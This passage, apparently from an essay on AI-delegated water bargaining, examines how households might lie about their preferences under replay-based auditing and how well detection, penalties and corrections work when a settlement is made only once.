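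This is simplest if households can pay each other. If they can adjust only the sluices, the auditor can't just average the release schedules. If half the reruns hold the water back until June and half release it in April, releasing half in each month might suit neither the orchards nor the vegetables. The auditor could instead choose the rerun whose settlement comes closest to giving each household its average payoff across the reruns.

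### Correcting the delegates but not the lies

The reruns use the same forms as the real talks, so any lie in a form affects both. An orchard owner who exaggerates her fallback still gains as much as before. Since she no longer gains from augmenting her delegate, lying is her best remaining way to get ahead.

Economists studied this temptation long before AI delegates existed. Nash's solution depends on the parties' attitudes to risk, and a party who fears a breakdown gets less. Suppose the owner and the grower are dividing 100 and both fallbacks are zero. The owner's satisfaction from an amount *x* is √*x*, which makes her averse to risk, while the grower values every unit equally. Nash's solution maximises √*x* × (100 − *x*), which gives the owner only 33.3. If she claims to value every unit equally too, she gets 50. She gains 16.7 by lying, more than she could have gained by augmenting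 her delegate.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed what happens when two parties dividing a single good can lie about how much they mind risk. Each party does best by claiming to mind risk as little as the rules allow, whatever the other claims. If both do this, they split the good evenly, so the lies do fairly little damage.

*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) considers parties who divide several goods and may both misstate their preferences. For Nash's solution and some others, one equilibrium gives the parties what they would have got by starting with equal incomes and trading at market prices according to their true preferences. This is encouraging for the valley, where households care about water in different months, but it shows only that lying can lead to a reasonable division. Other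 equilibria may be worse. The reruns also use language models instead of Nash's formula, so the lies that help a party most could be different.

Replay may even make lying easier. A settlement based on hundreds of reruns will be close to the average an owner saw in her rehearsals, whereas luck might have upset her plan in a single live negotiation. The valley would therefore have to put more effort into checking verifiable claims and limit how much unverifiable ones can affect the result.

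### When the households settle only once

If the households agree on the reservoir's objective once and for all, the auditor will only ever have one result per household. Suppose augmentation takes 10 from the other side each season and the standard deviation of a single result is 15. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch a cheat only 16% of the time and would flag about 15 honest households out of 300. More reruns would make the prediction more precise, but they wouldn't remove the luck in the one real result.

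Penalties can't make up for such a weak test. The penalty would have to be about 860 to deter the gain of 98 from cheating on a permanent settlement, at a discount factor of 0.9, and the owner's entire honest share is worth only 500.

A correction doesn't depend on proving anything about a particular household, so it is still useful when there is only one settlement. The auditor would have to remove at least 98% of the excess, though. Removing 80% was enough when the owner stood to gain for one season, but now it would leave her with 20 for an outlay of 2. Errors in the reruns also last as long as the settlement, so an error of 1 per season adds up to 10. Halving that error takes about 900 reruns instead of 225, at a cost of $54 per household. The households should finish the reruns before the settlement takes effect and anyone plants trees to suit it.
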